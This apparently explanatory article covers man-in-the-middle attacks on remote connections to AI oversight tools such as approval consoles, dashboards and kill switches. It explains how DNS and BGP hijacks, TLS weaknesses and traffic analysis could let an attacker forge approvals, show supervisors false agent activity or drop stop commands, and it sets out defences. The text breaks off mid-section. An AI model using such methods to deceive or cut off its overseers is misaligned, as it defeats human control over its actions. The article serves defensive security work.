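# Man-in-the-middle attacks on remote access to AI oversight tools

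## What AI oversight tools are and how people reach them remotely

An AI oversight tool is software that people use to watch, approve, restrict or stop an AI system. They usually work remotely, opening a web console in a browser, answering a notification on a phone or logging in to a server from another city, so the warnings they read and the commands they give cross networks that other people run. This exposes them to man-in-the-middle attacks (also called adversary-in-the-middle attacks), in which a third party secretly relays, and may alter, messages between two parties who believe they have a direct connection. A successful attack on an oversight tool could show a supervisor normal activity while the AI system misbehaves, or change a refusal into an approval before it reaches the system.

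### What the tools do

Most products on sale do several jobs at once, so it helps to sort them by function.

The most basic job of an oversight tool is to record what AI agents do. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by running commands and calling other programs. LangSmith, a monitoring service from the company LangChain, records an agent's instructions, replies, tool calls and errors as "traces", which customers can filter, compare and turn into dashboards. Microsoft Agent 365, on general release since May 2026, covers a whole organisation. Its registry lists every agent in use, including "shadow agents" outside official management, and the Microsoft admin centre shows a snapshot of their last 30 days of activity. Microsoft (2026) promoted the release with the line "You can't govern what you can't see". This is true, and it means that anyone who can change what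 the dashboard shows can influence how the agents are governed.

A dashboard only helps while somebody is looking at it, so these products also send alerts. In LangSmith, the operator (the person who uses an oversight tool to supervise an AI system) sets a threshold for errors, cost or delay over a window of five or fifteen minutes. One example alert from LangChain fires when more than 5% of runs in the past five minutes end in errors. The alert then goes to a chat channel, to a paging service such as PagerDuty, or to any web address by webhook, an automatic message from one program to another. LangChain advises customers to use HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, and to consider adding a shared secret so that the receiver can check where a webhook came from. The test button reports success even when the receiving program has rejected the message. LangChain therefore tells customers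 to check at the receiving end, because a lack of alerts can mean either that nothing is wrong or that alerts are not arriving.

Approval queues hold an action until a person has decided on it. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a deployment (the release of a new version of software into live use) can wait for a reviewer, who approves or rejects it in a browser. According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, approval also lets the job access any secrets in the target environment, typically the passwords and keys of the live system. The owners of an environment can stop people from approving runs that they started themselves. Administrators can skip the queue and start every waiting job unless the owners have switched that power off, which makes an administrator's login more useful to an attacker than a reviewer's.

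Permission settings decide in advance what an agent may do. Microsoft's *Agent Registry* describes a setting for an agent that browses the web on a virtual device. Administrators can allow all websites, only those on a list, or all except those on a list. A forged change to such a setting stays in force until somebody notices it, unlike a forged approval, which lets one action through.

Other oversight tools pause or stop an agent. ServiceNow, which sells workflow software, offers an AI Control Tower from which an administrator can pause or disable an agent centrally, and Microsoft lets administrators block an agent across an organisation. As of June 2026, an administrator using the "kill switch" from the identity company Okta had to disable three things by hand: the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the authorisation server that issues its access tokens. The agent can then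 get no new tokens, but the ones it already holds keep working until they expire or someone revokes them. Okta tells customers who need a near-real-time response to set up monitoring alerts and keep a written procedure for acting on them. In practice, stopping the agent therefore depends on a warning reaching a person over one connection and that person sending a command over another.

### Supervising from a phone

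The coding agents GitHub Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code run on the user's own computer, but both let the user continue a session from a phone or browser. With Copilot, the remote user can approve or deny the agent's requests to use a tool, a file path or a web address, accept or reject its plan, and cancel its current work. The user can also still respond from the terminal on the computer, and GitHub notes that Copilot CLI accepts whichever response arrives first. A false approval would therefore take effect if it arrived before the user's denial.

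Anthropic's *Continue local sessions from any device with Remote Control* describes a similar arrangement, which was still a research preview in May 2026. The computer makes outbound requests to Anthropic's servers, which pass messages between it and the phone, and it accepts no incoming connections. The traffic uses TLS (Transport Layer Security, which encrypts web connections and authenticates the server) and several short-lived credentials, each limited to a single purpose. GitHub's design also puts the vendor's servers between the phone and the computer, and it restricts each session to the account that started it. This prevents many attacks on the home network, but it also makes much of the security depend on the account, because anyone who can pass for the account holder can steer the agent.

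### Three links

For example, a company uses a software agent to maintain its online shop. The agent has finished version 2.4 of the checkout page and requests permission to deploy it. An operator at home opens a web console, reads the agent's test results and approves or refuses the request. An administrator, also working remotely, maintains the server that runs the console. The agent sends its activity records to the console and receives the operator's decision from it.

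The operator link connects the operator's browser or app to the oversight tool. It carries the login, the view of what the agent is doing, and the operator's decision. The administrator uses the administration link to manage the server, often through SSH (Secure Shell, a protocol for typing commands on a distant machine) or a remote desktop. This link carries less traffic but gives more control, since an administrator can typically change who may approve deployments, edit the queue or delete the logs. A machine link connects programs, here the agent and the console, so there is no person at either end to question an odd warning message.

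An attacker can get a bad release approved without interfering with the approval button on the operator link. If the attacker controls the machine link, they can send the console false test results, and an operator who reads them carefully will approve the release in good faith.

### Keys, signatures and tokens

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the simplest form, both ends hold the same secret key, so a browser and a server that have never communicated need a way to agree on one while someone else may be listening. Public-key cryptography solves this problem with pairs of keys. The owner publishes the public key and keeps the private key secret, and only the private key can decrypt what other people encrypt with the public one. Modern protocols use key pairs mostly to agree on a fresh shared key and to prove identity, then switch to the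 shared key because it is much faster.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 256 bits whether the input is one word or an entire program. Changing a single character gives a different result, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. If the operator's approval includes the hash of version 2.4, it covers only that code.

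To create a digital signature, the signer usually computes a hash of the message and uses a private key to produce the signature from that hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. Signing does not encrypt the message, so everyone on the network path may still be able to read it.

A public key does not identify its owner, so it is often accompanied by a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a named server or client. The signature usually comes from a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers and other software trust to sign certificates. When the operator opens the console, the server presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The browser normally does not present a certificate, so the console needs another way to recognise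 the operator.

That other way is a login followed by a session token. After the operator signs in, the console sends the browser a long random string, usually in a cookie. The browser attaches it to every later request so the operator doesn't have to log in again each time. An API key serves much the same purpose for a program, such as the agent when it delivers its records, and often stays valid for months. Session cookies and most API keys are bearer tokens, credentials that work for whoever holds them.

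### What an attacker can take away

Security engineers divide "a secure connection" into several properties, which are worth considering separately because an attacker may need to break only one.

Confidentiality means that only the intended parties can read the messages. Without it, an outsider can read the agent's activity records, which may contain source code, customer data or a password pasted into a prompt. The outsider may also copy the operator's session token, which they could use to act as the operator.

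Integrity means that messages arrive unaltered. Without it, an attacker can change an operator's "refuse" to "approve" between the browser and the console, or change a failed test result from the agent to a pass before it reaches the operator.

Authentication lets each side verify who the other is. Without it, an operator may type a password into a fake copy of the console. On the machine link, an attacker's program could pose as the agent and send reassuring records while the real agent does something else.

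Freshness, the assurance that a message is new, is easier to overlook. For example, an attacker could record the operator's approval of version 2.4 on Monday and resend it on Thursday, when version 2.5 is awaiting approval. The signature is still valid because the message is genuine and unaltered. The console has no basis for rejecting it unless the approval names the version or carries a number that the console will accept only once.

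Availability means that the link works when somebody needs it. An attacker on the path can destroy it by discarding the traffic, which takes no cryptographic skill and which cryptography can't prevent. The harm depends on what the system does when it loses contact. A queued deployment keeps waiting, which is safe but inconvenient. An agent already at work may carry on without receiving the operator's stop command. Anthropic's remote sessions time out, and the process exits, if the computer is awake but can't reach the network for roughly ten minutes. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of the feature, but it is arguably the better behaviour when a supervisor has lost contact.

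### The attack itself

Suppose the operator's browser and the console used encryption but no certificates. The browser requests the console's public key. An attacker on the path intercepts the reply, keeps the console's key and sends the browser the attacker's own key instead. The browser then encrypts the operator's password and decision with the attacker's key. The attacker decrypts them, can change them, encrypts the result with the console's real key and sends it on. Both ends have a working encrypted connection. Stronger encryption would not have helped, because without authentication the browser could not verify whose key it had received.

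Passive eavesdropping is a weaker attack than a man-in-the-middle attack. The eavesdropper only copies traffic, and sound encryption makes the copies useless. A man in the middle has to impersonate each end to the other, which is harder and riskier because the attacker may have to present a certificate that the browser rejects.

A break-in at either end of the connection is a different kind of attack from interception. Malicious software on the operator's laptop reads the screen after the browser has decrypted everything, and an intruder on the console's server can edit the approval queue directly. Both work even if the connection is secure. But attackers do move from one kind of attack to the other. For example, someone who intercepts an administrator's login can use it to break into the server.

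### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest technical duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement, and AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The agent in the online shop would probably not be high-risk. Article 14 of the Act (reproduced by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk in *Article 14*) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to monitor the system, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

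The cybersecurity provisions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* require high-risk systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. Neither Article 14 nor Article 15 mentions the connection between the overseer and the system, but a stop button hardly satisfies Article 14 if an outsider can discard its command, and a forged approval looks very much like altering a system's use. This is an inference from the wording, and it is weaker where the oversight tool is a separate product from another vendor.

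As of December 2026, neither article applies. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amending regulation available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, set the dates at 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Companies preparing to comply have little official detail to work from. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

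### How good the evidence is

There seems to be no public case of a network interception aimed specifically at an AI oversight tool, though a thorough search of incident reports could turn one up. Even a true absence of public cases would be weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because a careful interception leaves few traces and companies have little reason to publicise one.

Academic work on agent security has mostly focused on topics other than remote access to oversight tools. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, screened 743 records and kept 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About 66% of those concerned what the model takes in, above all prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the agent will read. Only 4.7% concerned flaws in how agents act, such as tool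 misuse. However, the search terms targeted attacks on agents, so the review could easily have missed network-security papers about monitoring consoles.

The remaining evidence is indirect. It comes from attacks on ordinary remote access and from flaws, since patched, in AI monitoring and control software such as LangSmith and the open-source agent OpenClaw. It is good evidence of how an attack on an oversight tool would work, because an approval console is a web application, its server takes administrator logins like any other server, and the same missing checks will expose both. It is much weaker evidence of how often anyone attacks oversight tools this way, or of how much damage an attacker could do before an operator noticed.

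## How an attacker gets between the operator and the tool

To relay or alter the operator's traffic, an attacker first needs it to pass through a machine they control. A dozen or so machines usually pass the traffic along between a laptop at home and the console holding the checkout release, and the operator's employer may own none of them. TLS makes this tolerable because, while it works, a machine on the path can carry the operator's decision but can't read or change it. The machine can still do other things, depending on where it sits on the path.

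### From the laptop to the internet provider

The connection starts on the local network, which the operator shares with their household or, in a café, with strangers. Another person on the same Wi-Fi may be able to capture the laptop's traffic or divert it through their own machine, and whoever runs a public hotspot already handles that traffic. If the encryption is intact, they can see the address of the console's server and the time and size of every message. They can usually see the server's name too, because most browsers still send it unencrypted when they open a TLS connection. They can also cut the connection, but they can't read or alter the messages.

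The home router carries the same traffic, but it is a better position for an attacker, who can often take it over from another country and keep control for months. When the operator's laptop joins the network, the router normally gives it the address of a Domain Name System (DNS) server, which translates names such as console.example.com into the numerical addresses that networks use. Whoever runs that server sees the name of every site the operator visits and can reply with a false address. The browser would then connect to the attacker's machine while showing the correct name in the address bar. But the attacker's machine lacks the private key for the console's certificate, so the operator gets a warning instead of a login page.

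Beyond the router, the internet provider carries all of the household's traffic and by default also runs the DNS server the household uses. A dishonest employee, an intruder or a government with power over the provider could therefore watch or redirect the traffic of thousands of customers at once. The Russian group Secret Blizzard did this to embassies in Moscow. An attacker at the provider would still have to get past the certificate check to impersonate the tool.

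### The Forest Blizzard campaign

Forest Blizzard, a Russian military intelligence group also known as APT28 and Fancy Bear, ran a large spying operation by changing routers' DNS settings. Microsoft dates the large-scale campaign to at least August 2025. Lumen, an internet backbone company that tracked it separately, found limited activity from May 2025. *APT28 exploit routers to enable DNS hijacking operations* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the group's hostile DNS servers back to 2024.

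The group exploited known flaws in old routers, mostly MikroTik and TP-Link models, and changed their DNS settings to point to a server it controlled. The routers then passed this setting on to the laptops and phones connected to them. A Lumen engineer told the security news site Krebs on Security (2026) that the group did this without installing malware on the routers.

According to Microsoft, the hostile DNS servers generally passed lookups through unchanged, so people reached the real services without interruption. This kept the campaign hidden while the group collected the domain names each network looked up. The NCSC considered this first stage "opportunistic in nature", as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian APT28 Hackers Hijack Routers to Steal Credentials, UK Security Agency Warns*. The group probably gathered a large pool of users first, then picked out those likely to have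 intelligence value.

For a few targets, the servers gave false answers. Microsoft saw this with some Outlook on the web domains and with servers belonging to at least three government organisations in Africa. In the Outlook cases, the victim's browser connected to a machine that posed as the Microsoft service, and displayed a warning because the machine's certificate was invalid. The group could read the session only if the user clicked through the warning. Its machine then relayed the traffic to the real service and could read all of it, including the access token issued after a successful multi-factor login.

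Interception therefore depended on users ignoring the warning. Lumen says the attack "required no interaction from the end user", but the steps it describes include a warning that the user ignores or clicks through. Some people evidently did so, because Lumen saw connections from the interception servers to email services, which it takes as a sign of hijacked accounts. Neither company says how many users turned back at the warning, which would be the most useful figure for deciding how far to rely on it.

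Forest Blizzard was after email and government data, but it could have targeted an approval console with the same technique just by adding the console's name to the list of names that received false answers.

### Why the victim counts differ

Krebs on Security reported that the hackers had taken tokens from users on more than 18,000 networks. Microsoft used a different measure and identified over 200 organisations and 5,000 consumer devices affected by the hostile DNS servers.

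The figure of 18,000 comes from Lumen, which observes traffic between networks. From 12 December 2025 to 13 January 2026, it saw more than 290,000 internet addresses send at least one lookup to the hostile servers. About 40,000 did so at least five times, and 18,000 at least ten times. Lumen has moderate confidence that addresses with ten or more lookups were victims. A home or small office typically has one public address for all its devices, so it is fair to call these addresses "networks". Microsoft counted the organisations and devices it could identify, presumably from its own security data, so its total would miss many households that Lumen could see.

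Neither company counted intercepted sessions. Krebs on Security claims more than Lumen's data supports, because a user whose lookups went to a hostile server lost a token only if they also visited a targeted service and ignored the warning.

### Hijacking the route

Even when DNS gives the right address, traffic can end up at the wrong machine. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce the blocks of addresses they can reach. BGP has no built-in way to check that a network has the right to announce a block, and where two announcements overlap, routers choose the one for the smaller block. A network that falsely announces a smaller block containing the console server's address can therefore attract traffic from operators in many countries without touching their laptops or routers.

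The attacker would normally still need a certificate. In 2018, attackers hijacked the route to Amazon's DNS service and sent users of the cryptocurrency site MyEtherWallet to an impostor. According to Kentik, a network-monitoring company, the victims clicked past a certificate error. But an attacker can also use a hijacked route to get a genuine certificate, because certificate authorities rely on the same routes as everyone else. Before signing, an authority commonly asks the applicant to place some data on the server at the domain name, then connects to that name to check. If the attacker has hijacked the route, the authority reaches the attacker's server, finds the right data and issues the certificate. *Attackers exploit fundamental flaw in the web's security* (Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes such an attack on the Korean cryptocurrency exchange KLAYswap, whose users lost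 about $2 million.

In August 2026, an attacker did the same to Softaculous, the company behind Virtualizor, a tool for managing virtual machines. According to Virtualizor's *Security Incident* (2026), the hijack lasted about 33 hours, with a lull of about eleven hours in the middle. The false route covered 256 addresses from a much larger block belonging to the hosting company Hetzner, including those of the software update servers and the site where customers log in and pay. At the peak, about 72% of 368 monitoring points around the world had a route leading to the attacker. Ipregistry's *A 33-Hour BGP Hijack Passed RPKI, Fooled Let's Encrypt, and Shipped Malware* (2026) reports that the certificate appeared in a public log 33 minutes after the first false announcement. The certificate was valid for 26 names, so browsers gave no warning.

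Let's Encrypt, the authority that issued the certificate, already guarded against route hijacks by checking each name from five places on the internet, because a local hijack will fool only some of them. This hijack had spread so widely that enough of the five reached the attacker for the check to pass. Networks can also publish signed records of who may announce their addresses, through a system called RPKI. Hetzner had published one, but it allowed announcements for blocks as small as 256 addresses. The attacker forged the path so that the route appeared to start at Hetzner, and networks that checked the record accepted it. Madory (2026) argues in *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor* that a stricter record would have limited the spread enough for Let's Encrypt's checks to work. Hetzner has since tightened its record.

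The attacker used this position to deliver a malicious update to a few servers, whose software did not verify update signatures. Customers who logged in during the hijack may have given the attacker their passwords. Softaculous can't produce a full list of affected servers because its logs don't include the diverted connections. The owner of a hijacked approval console would have the same difficulty finding out which operators had reached the wrong server, unless the attacker had relayed their sessions to the real one.

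An operator can do little about this, so the defence falls mainly to the tool's vendor and its hosting company. Madory recommends monitoring for unexpected announcements of one's own addresses. In this case, nearly all the traffic for a Hetzner block was suddenly passing through a little-known hosting provider, which should have stood out. Hetzner eventually announced the 256-address block itself, and the diversion stopped within minutes. It then withdrew the announcement, and the false route returned about five and a half hours later. A newer kind of signed record, which lists the networks that may carry a company's traffic, would have exposed the forged path. However, Ipregistry reports that under 3% of networks had published one by September 2026.

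### What encrypted traffic reveals

An attacker who can't defeat the certificate check can still watch the encrypted traffic. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens, and many services send each token as soon as it is ready. TLS hides the words, but each encrypted message is as long as the original plus a constant, so the attacker sees a sequence of sizes and pauses that varies with the text.

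In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft measured how much this sequence reveals about the topic of a conversation. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, mixed in with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering questions from the size and timing of the encrypted replies, keeping 20 of the 100 versions for testing. Their score is higher when a classifier finds more of the target conversations with fewer false alarms. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. Amazon's models resisted the attack best, with scores between 71% and 78%.

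Real surveillance is harder because very few conversations concern any one topic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results onto traffic with one target conversation for every 10,000 others. For the same 17 models, they found an eavesdropper could pick out between 5% and 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. This is alarming, but the test was small. For three OpenAI models, all the flagged conversations are on the topic when the classifier finds a fifth of the targets, but the share falls to 10.5% when it finds half. A single false alarm among roughly 2,300 unrelated questions would be enough to explain that drop. In a summary of the work, Microsoft (2025) also cautions that real traffic could give different results from these projections.

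The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or did not respond. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text of varying length to each streamed message, and Mistral does something similar. In a test on GPT-4o mini hosted by Microsoft, this padding lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft considers the remaining risk no longer practical. The drop is under five points, but a small drop can matter a lot when the topic is rare. In the main experiment, the classifier scored 93.4% on the same model without padding, and 98% of the conversations it flagged were false alarms when it tried to find a tenth of the targets. That estimate comes from the same small test, so it supports Microsoft's view but doesn't settle the matter.

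Other researchers have tried to recover the words themselves. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2024 attack that used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of a model's responses. Several providers now pad their messages or send tokens in batches, and *SkillWatermark* (2026) describes the attack as ineffective when they do.

Padding may do less to disguise an agent, because the pattern of traffic over a whole task can reveal what the agent is doing. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded the encrypted traffic of small teams of agents doing ten kinds of task, such as coding, bargaining and contract analysis. Their classifier identified the kind of task with up to 90.7% accuracy. The tasks differed in message size, the number of exchanges and the pauses between them, and padding individual messages would leave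 much of that visible. The experiment was easier than real surveillance because the agents all used one small model on the researchers' own server and the classifier only had to choose from ten kinds of task.

None of these experiments involved an approval console, but an attacker on the operator's network path could probably tell when the agent was busy and when the operator was responding. If the attacker could also drop traffic, they might use this timing to choose when to cut the connection.

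### Defences on the path

A company can supply its operators with routers that it updates and configures itself, with remote administration closed to the public internet. This would have removed the weakness that Forest Blizzard relied on. Malwarebytes' *Russian hacking group targets home and small office routers* (2026) notes that major internet providers don't typically supply the TP-Link model that the NCSC singled out, so a router from a large provider may also be safer than an old one from a shop. But business equipment needs maintenance too, and Lumen saw the same attackers target older Fortinet firewalls. A managed home router also doesn't protect an operator who approves a release from a hotel.

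DNS lookups need to be encrypted, and the answers need to be verified. Encryption stops people on the local network from reading or changing lookups on their way to the DNS server, but a hostile server can still return false answers, and one of Forest Blizzard's servers accepted encrypted lookups. The company should configure the laptop to use a particular DNS server and verify its identity, regardless of the router's settings. A system called DNSSEC adds signatures to the answers, so that software can check them against what the owner of the name published. It works only for names whose owners sign their records, and many laptops rely on the DNS server to do the checking, which doesn't help if that server is hostile. Neither measure would have prevented the Softaculous hijack, in which the DNS answers were correct.

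An encrypted tunnel, usually a VPN, carries the operator's traffic past the local network, the router and the provider to a network that the company trusts. DNS lookups have to go through the tunnel too, or the router's DNS server can still answer them. If the console is inside the trusted network, the tunnel protects the traffic well, apart from weaknesses in the VPN itself. If the console is a cloud service, the traffic leaves the tunnel at the far end and crosses the internet, where a route hijack can still divert it. Microsoft suggests a VPN as an extra precaution against traffic analysis. A VPN hides from a local observer which service the operator is using, but ordinary tunnels leave much of the traffic's size and timing pattern intact.

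Companies can also look for changes to DNS settings. They often can't inspect an employee's router, but in the Forest Blizzard campaign the hostile setting reached connected Windows machines, where security software could detect it. Laptops get new DNS settings whenever they join another network, so an alert on every change would produce many false alarms. Checking the new server against a list of known ones is more useful. This check can still miss an attack, because many routers give laptops the router's own address as the DNS server and then forward the lookups. An attacker can change where the router forwards them without changing anything on the laptop. Correcting hijacked settings stops the redirection, but Microsoft warns that it won't remove an attacker who has already stolen credentials. The company also has to end the operator's open sessions and replace any password the attacker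 may have seen.

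## How TLS proves which server answered, and how that proof fails

To get past the browser's certificate check, Forest Blizzard needed users to ignore a warning, while the Softaculous hijacker had a certificate that passed. Without the check, diverting the traffic would have been enough, because two machines can each agree on a secret key with the attacker instead of with each other.

### Agreeing on a key with the wrong party

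Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976, lets two machines agree on a secret key while other people listen. Real systems use enormous numbers, but the method works the same way with small ones.

The operator's browser and the console first agree, in public, on a prime number p = 23 and a base g = 5. All the arithmetic is modulo 23, which means only the remainder after division by 23 is kept. The browser picks a secret number, 6, and sends 5⁶ mod 23, which is 8. The console picks its own secret, 15, and sends 5¹⁵ mod 23, which is 19. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret. The browser computes 19⁶ mod 23 and the console computes 8¹⁵ mod 23. Both get 2, because both calculations equal 5⁶ˣ¹⁵ mod 23. The two sides now share the key 2, which neither of them sent.

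An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 8 and 19, and needs one of the secrets to compute the key. With a prime this small, they can find one by trying every possibility. With a well-chosen prime of 2,048 bits, nobody knows a practical way to find one on today's computers.

An attacker who can change the messages can pick a secret of their own, 13, compute 5¹³ mod 23 = 21, and send 21 to both sides in place of the real values. They don't need to find either side's secret.

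| | Operator's browser | Attacker | Console |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret number | 6 | 13 | 15 |
| Public value sent | 8 | 21 | 19 |
| Public value received | 21 | 8 and 19 | 21 |
| Resulting key | 18 | 18 and 7 | 7 |

The browser computes 21⁶ mod 23 = 18, and the attacker gets the same key from 8¹³ mod 23. The console computes 21¹⁵ mod 23 = 7, which the attacker gets from 19¹³ mod 23. When the operator refuses version 2.4 of the checkout page, the browser encrypts "refuse" with key 18. The attacker decrypts it, changes it to "approve" and encrypts that with key 7. The browser can't detect that the 21 didn't come from the console.

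### The TLS 1.3 handshake

TLS solves this problem with a signature. The current standard, which Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, sets out, begins every connection with an exchange called the handshake. With the numbers from the example, and no attacker, it goes as follows:

1. The browser sends a ClientHello. This contains a fresh random number, the TLS versions and encryption methods that the browser accepts, and its public value for the key exchange, 8.
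2. The console replies with a ServerHello, which contains its choice from those options, its own random number and its public value, 19. Both sides can now compute the shared key, and they encrypt the rest of the handshake.
3. The console sends EncryptedExtensions, a message for any remaining settings.
4. The console sends its Certificate, usually with the certificates that link it to a trusted authority.
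5. The console sends a CertificateVerify, a signature that it makes with the private key belonging to the certificate.
6. The console sends a Finished message. This is a kind of checksum over the handshake so far, which only someone with the shared key can compute.
7. The browser checks all of this and replies with a Finished message of its own. The operator's login and decisions can then follow.

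The signature in step 5 covers a hash of every handshake message up to and including the certificate. Before signing, the console puts 64 spaces, the label "TLS 1.3, server CertificateVerify" and a zero byte in front of the hash. The label prevents anyone from passing off a client's signature as a server's. The spaces block an attack that worked on older versions of TLS, where attackers could obtain a signature on a message whose first 32 bytes they had chosen.

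The attacker in the example can't get past this step. The browser has sent 8 and received 21, but the console has received 21 and sent 19. The console signs a hash of the messages it sent and received. If the attacker forwards that signature, the browser finds that it doesn't match its own messages and ends the connection. The attacker needs a signature over 8 and 21, and only the console's private key can produce one. They could instead pass on the original 8 and 19 unchanged, and the signature would be valid. But the shared key would then be 2, which the attacker couldn't compute with realistic numbers, so they could only relay traffic they can't read.

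A signature over the 19 alone would also have stopped this swap, but signing the whole exchange prevents other attacks. The browser's random number and public value are new each time, so a signature recorded yesterday won't match today's connection. An attacker also can't delete the stronger encryption methods from the ClientHello to push both sides towards a weak one, because the two sides would have different records of the handshake.

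The secret numbers are temporary too. If both sides have erased them, someone who records the operator's traffic and steals the console's private key a year later still can't decrypt the recording. But the thief can impersonate the console for as long as browsers accept the certificate.

After the handshake, both sides count the encrypted messages and use the count in the encryption. If an attacker changes, repeats or reorders a message, decryption fails and the connection closes. The exception is an optional feature called 0-RTT, which saves time by letting a returning browser send data with its ClientHello, before the server replies. An attacker can record this data and send it again, so a console that accepted approvals this way might process the same approval twice. NCSC's *Using TLS to protect data* advises against enabling 0-RTT unless the software is known to handle repeated messages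 safely.

### When the operator's computer signs as well

In an ordinary TLS connection only the server proves its identity, and the console relies on the login to recognise the operator. Mutual TLS adds a certificate for the client. The console sends a CertificateRequest after its EncryptedExtensions, and the operator's laptop answers with its own Certificate and CertificateVerify before its Finished message. The laptop's signature covers everything up to the console's Finished message, plus the laptop's certificate, so it also covers the console's certificate and both public values.

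This makes the signature useless on any other connection. Suppose the operator ignores a warning and connects to the attacker's machine, which asks for the laptop's certificate and receives a valid signature. That signature covers 8, 21 and the attacker's certificate. If the attacker forwards it to the real console, the console checks it against the messages on their own connection, which contain 21, 19 and the console's certificate, and rejects it. A password is the same string on every connection, so it still works when an attacker forwards it.

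The attacker can still show the operator a fake console, read whatever the operator types into it, and display a stop button that does nothing. But the attacker can't use the laptop's signature to act as the operator on the real console.

This protection works only if the console requires a certificate. Rescorla's standard lets a server continue without authenticating the client when the client has no certificate, or has one that the server can't trace to an authority it trusts. If the administrator has made certificates optional, an attacker can connect without one and log in with a stolen password. The laptop can't detect this setting from the handshake, which doesn't show whether the server accepted the client's identity. The company also has to issue a certificate for every operator's device, protect the private keys and revoke the certificate when someone loses a laptop.

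### What the client has to check

So far, we have assumed that the browser knows the console's true public key. In practice, it learns the key from the certificate, and anyone can make a certificate that contains the console's name and their own key. The signature in the handshake proves only that the sender holds the private key for the certificate they sent. The browser therefore needs to check the certificate in four ways.

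The certificate must list the name the operator asked for. Without this check, an attacker could buy a domain, get a genuine certificate for it and present that certificate as the console's.

The current date must fall between the certificate's start and end dates, because the company may have sold the domain or lost control of the key since the authority issued the certificate.

The certificate must also lead back to an authority the browser trusts. Usually an intermediate authority has signed the console's certificate, and a higher authority has signed the intermediate's. The chain ends at a root certificate already on the device, which normally came with the operating system or browser. The browser can't rely on a root certificate sent over the connection, since an attacker could send a false one.

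The last and least reliable of the four checks is whether the authority has revoked the certificate, typically because someone stole the key. Browsers can consult a list of revoked certificates, ask the authority directly, or accept a recent signed answer that the server sends with its certificate. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, requires authorities to revoke within 24 hours in some circumstances. Yet the forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) acknowledges that revocation often doesn't happen as it should, and that direct queries are slow and sometimes time out. Clients have commonly accepted the certificate when no answer arrives, and an attacker on the path can block the answer.

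A program that skips these checks still encrypts its traffic, but an active attacker can read all of it. This mainly affects connections between programs, where no browser enforces the checks.

### Ignored warnings and unencrypted first visits

When a check fails, the browser often lets the user click past the warning. A website can remove that choice with HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS), an instruction it sends to the browser over a valid HTTPS connection. For a period the site sets, often a year, the browser uses only HTTPS for that name and gives the user no way past a certificate error. An operator whose browser had stored this instruction for the console couldn't click through to an impostor.

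HSTS takes one line of configuration, but it makes the company's own mistakes more serious. If the console's certificate expires over a weekend, operators can't click past the error to reach the real console either. Approvals can wait until somebody renews the certificate, but a stop command may be too urgent to wait, so the company needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on that certificate.

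An attacker can avoid the certificate warning if the operator's first request is unencrypted, which can happen when someone types the console's name without "https" or follows an old link. The attacker answers the request and keeps communicating with the operator over plain HTTP, while using HTTPS to communicate with the console. The browser never receives a certificate to check, so at most it shows a "not secure" label in the address bar. Many consoles redirect unencrypted visitors to HTTPS, but an attacker on the path can block the redirect. Some browsers now try HTTPS first, which helps, but an attacker can make that attempt fail, and a browser that then falls back to HTTP is still exposed.

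HSTS doesn't protect the first visit, because the browser on a new laptop has not yet received the instruction. Browser makers therefore ship a list of domains that require HTTPS from the start, and website owners can apply to have theirs added. NCSC recommends joining this "preload" list as well as using HSTS, and marking cookies as "secure" so that the browser won't send a session token over an unencrypted connection. The main drawback of preloading is that an entry generally covers every name under the domain. A forgotten internal page that still uses HTTP will stop working, and a company that wants to leave the list may wait months for the removal to reach its users' browsers.

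### The hostile root certificates in Moscow

None of this helps if the attacker can add a root certificate to the operator's laptop. They can then sign a certificate for any name, and the browser will accept it without a warning.

Secret Blizzard, a group that the US cybersecurity agency CISA attributes to Russia's Federal Security Service, did this to embassy staff in Moscow. Microsoft saw the campaign in February 2025 and says it had been running since at least 2024. The group intercepted traffic at the internet provider level, probably through Russia's lawful-interception systems.

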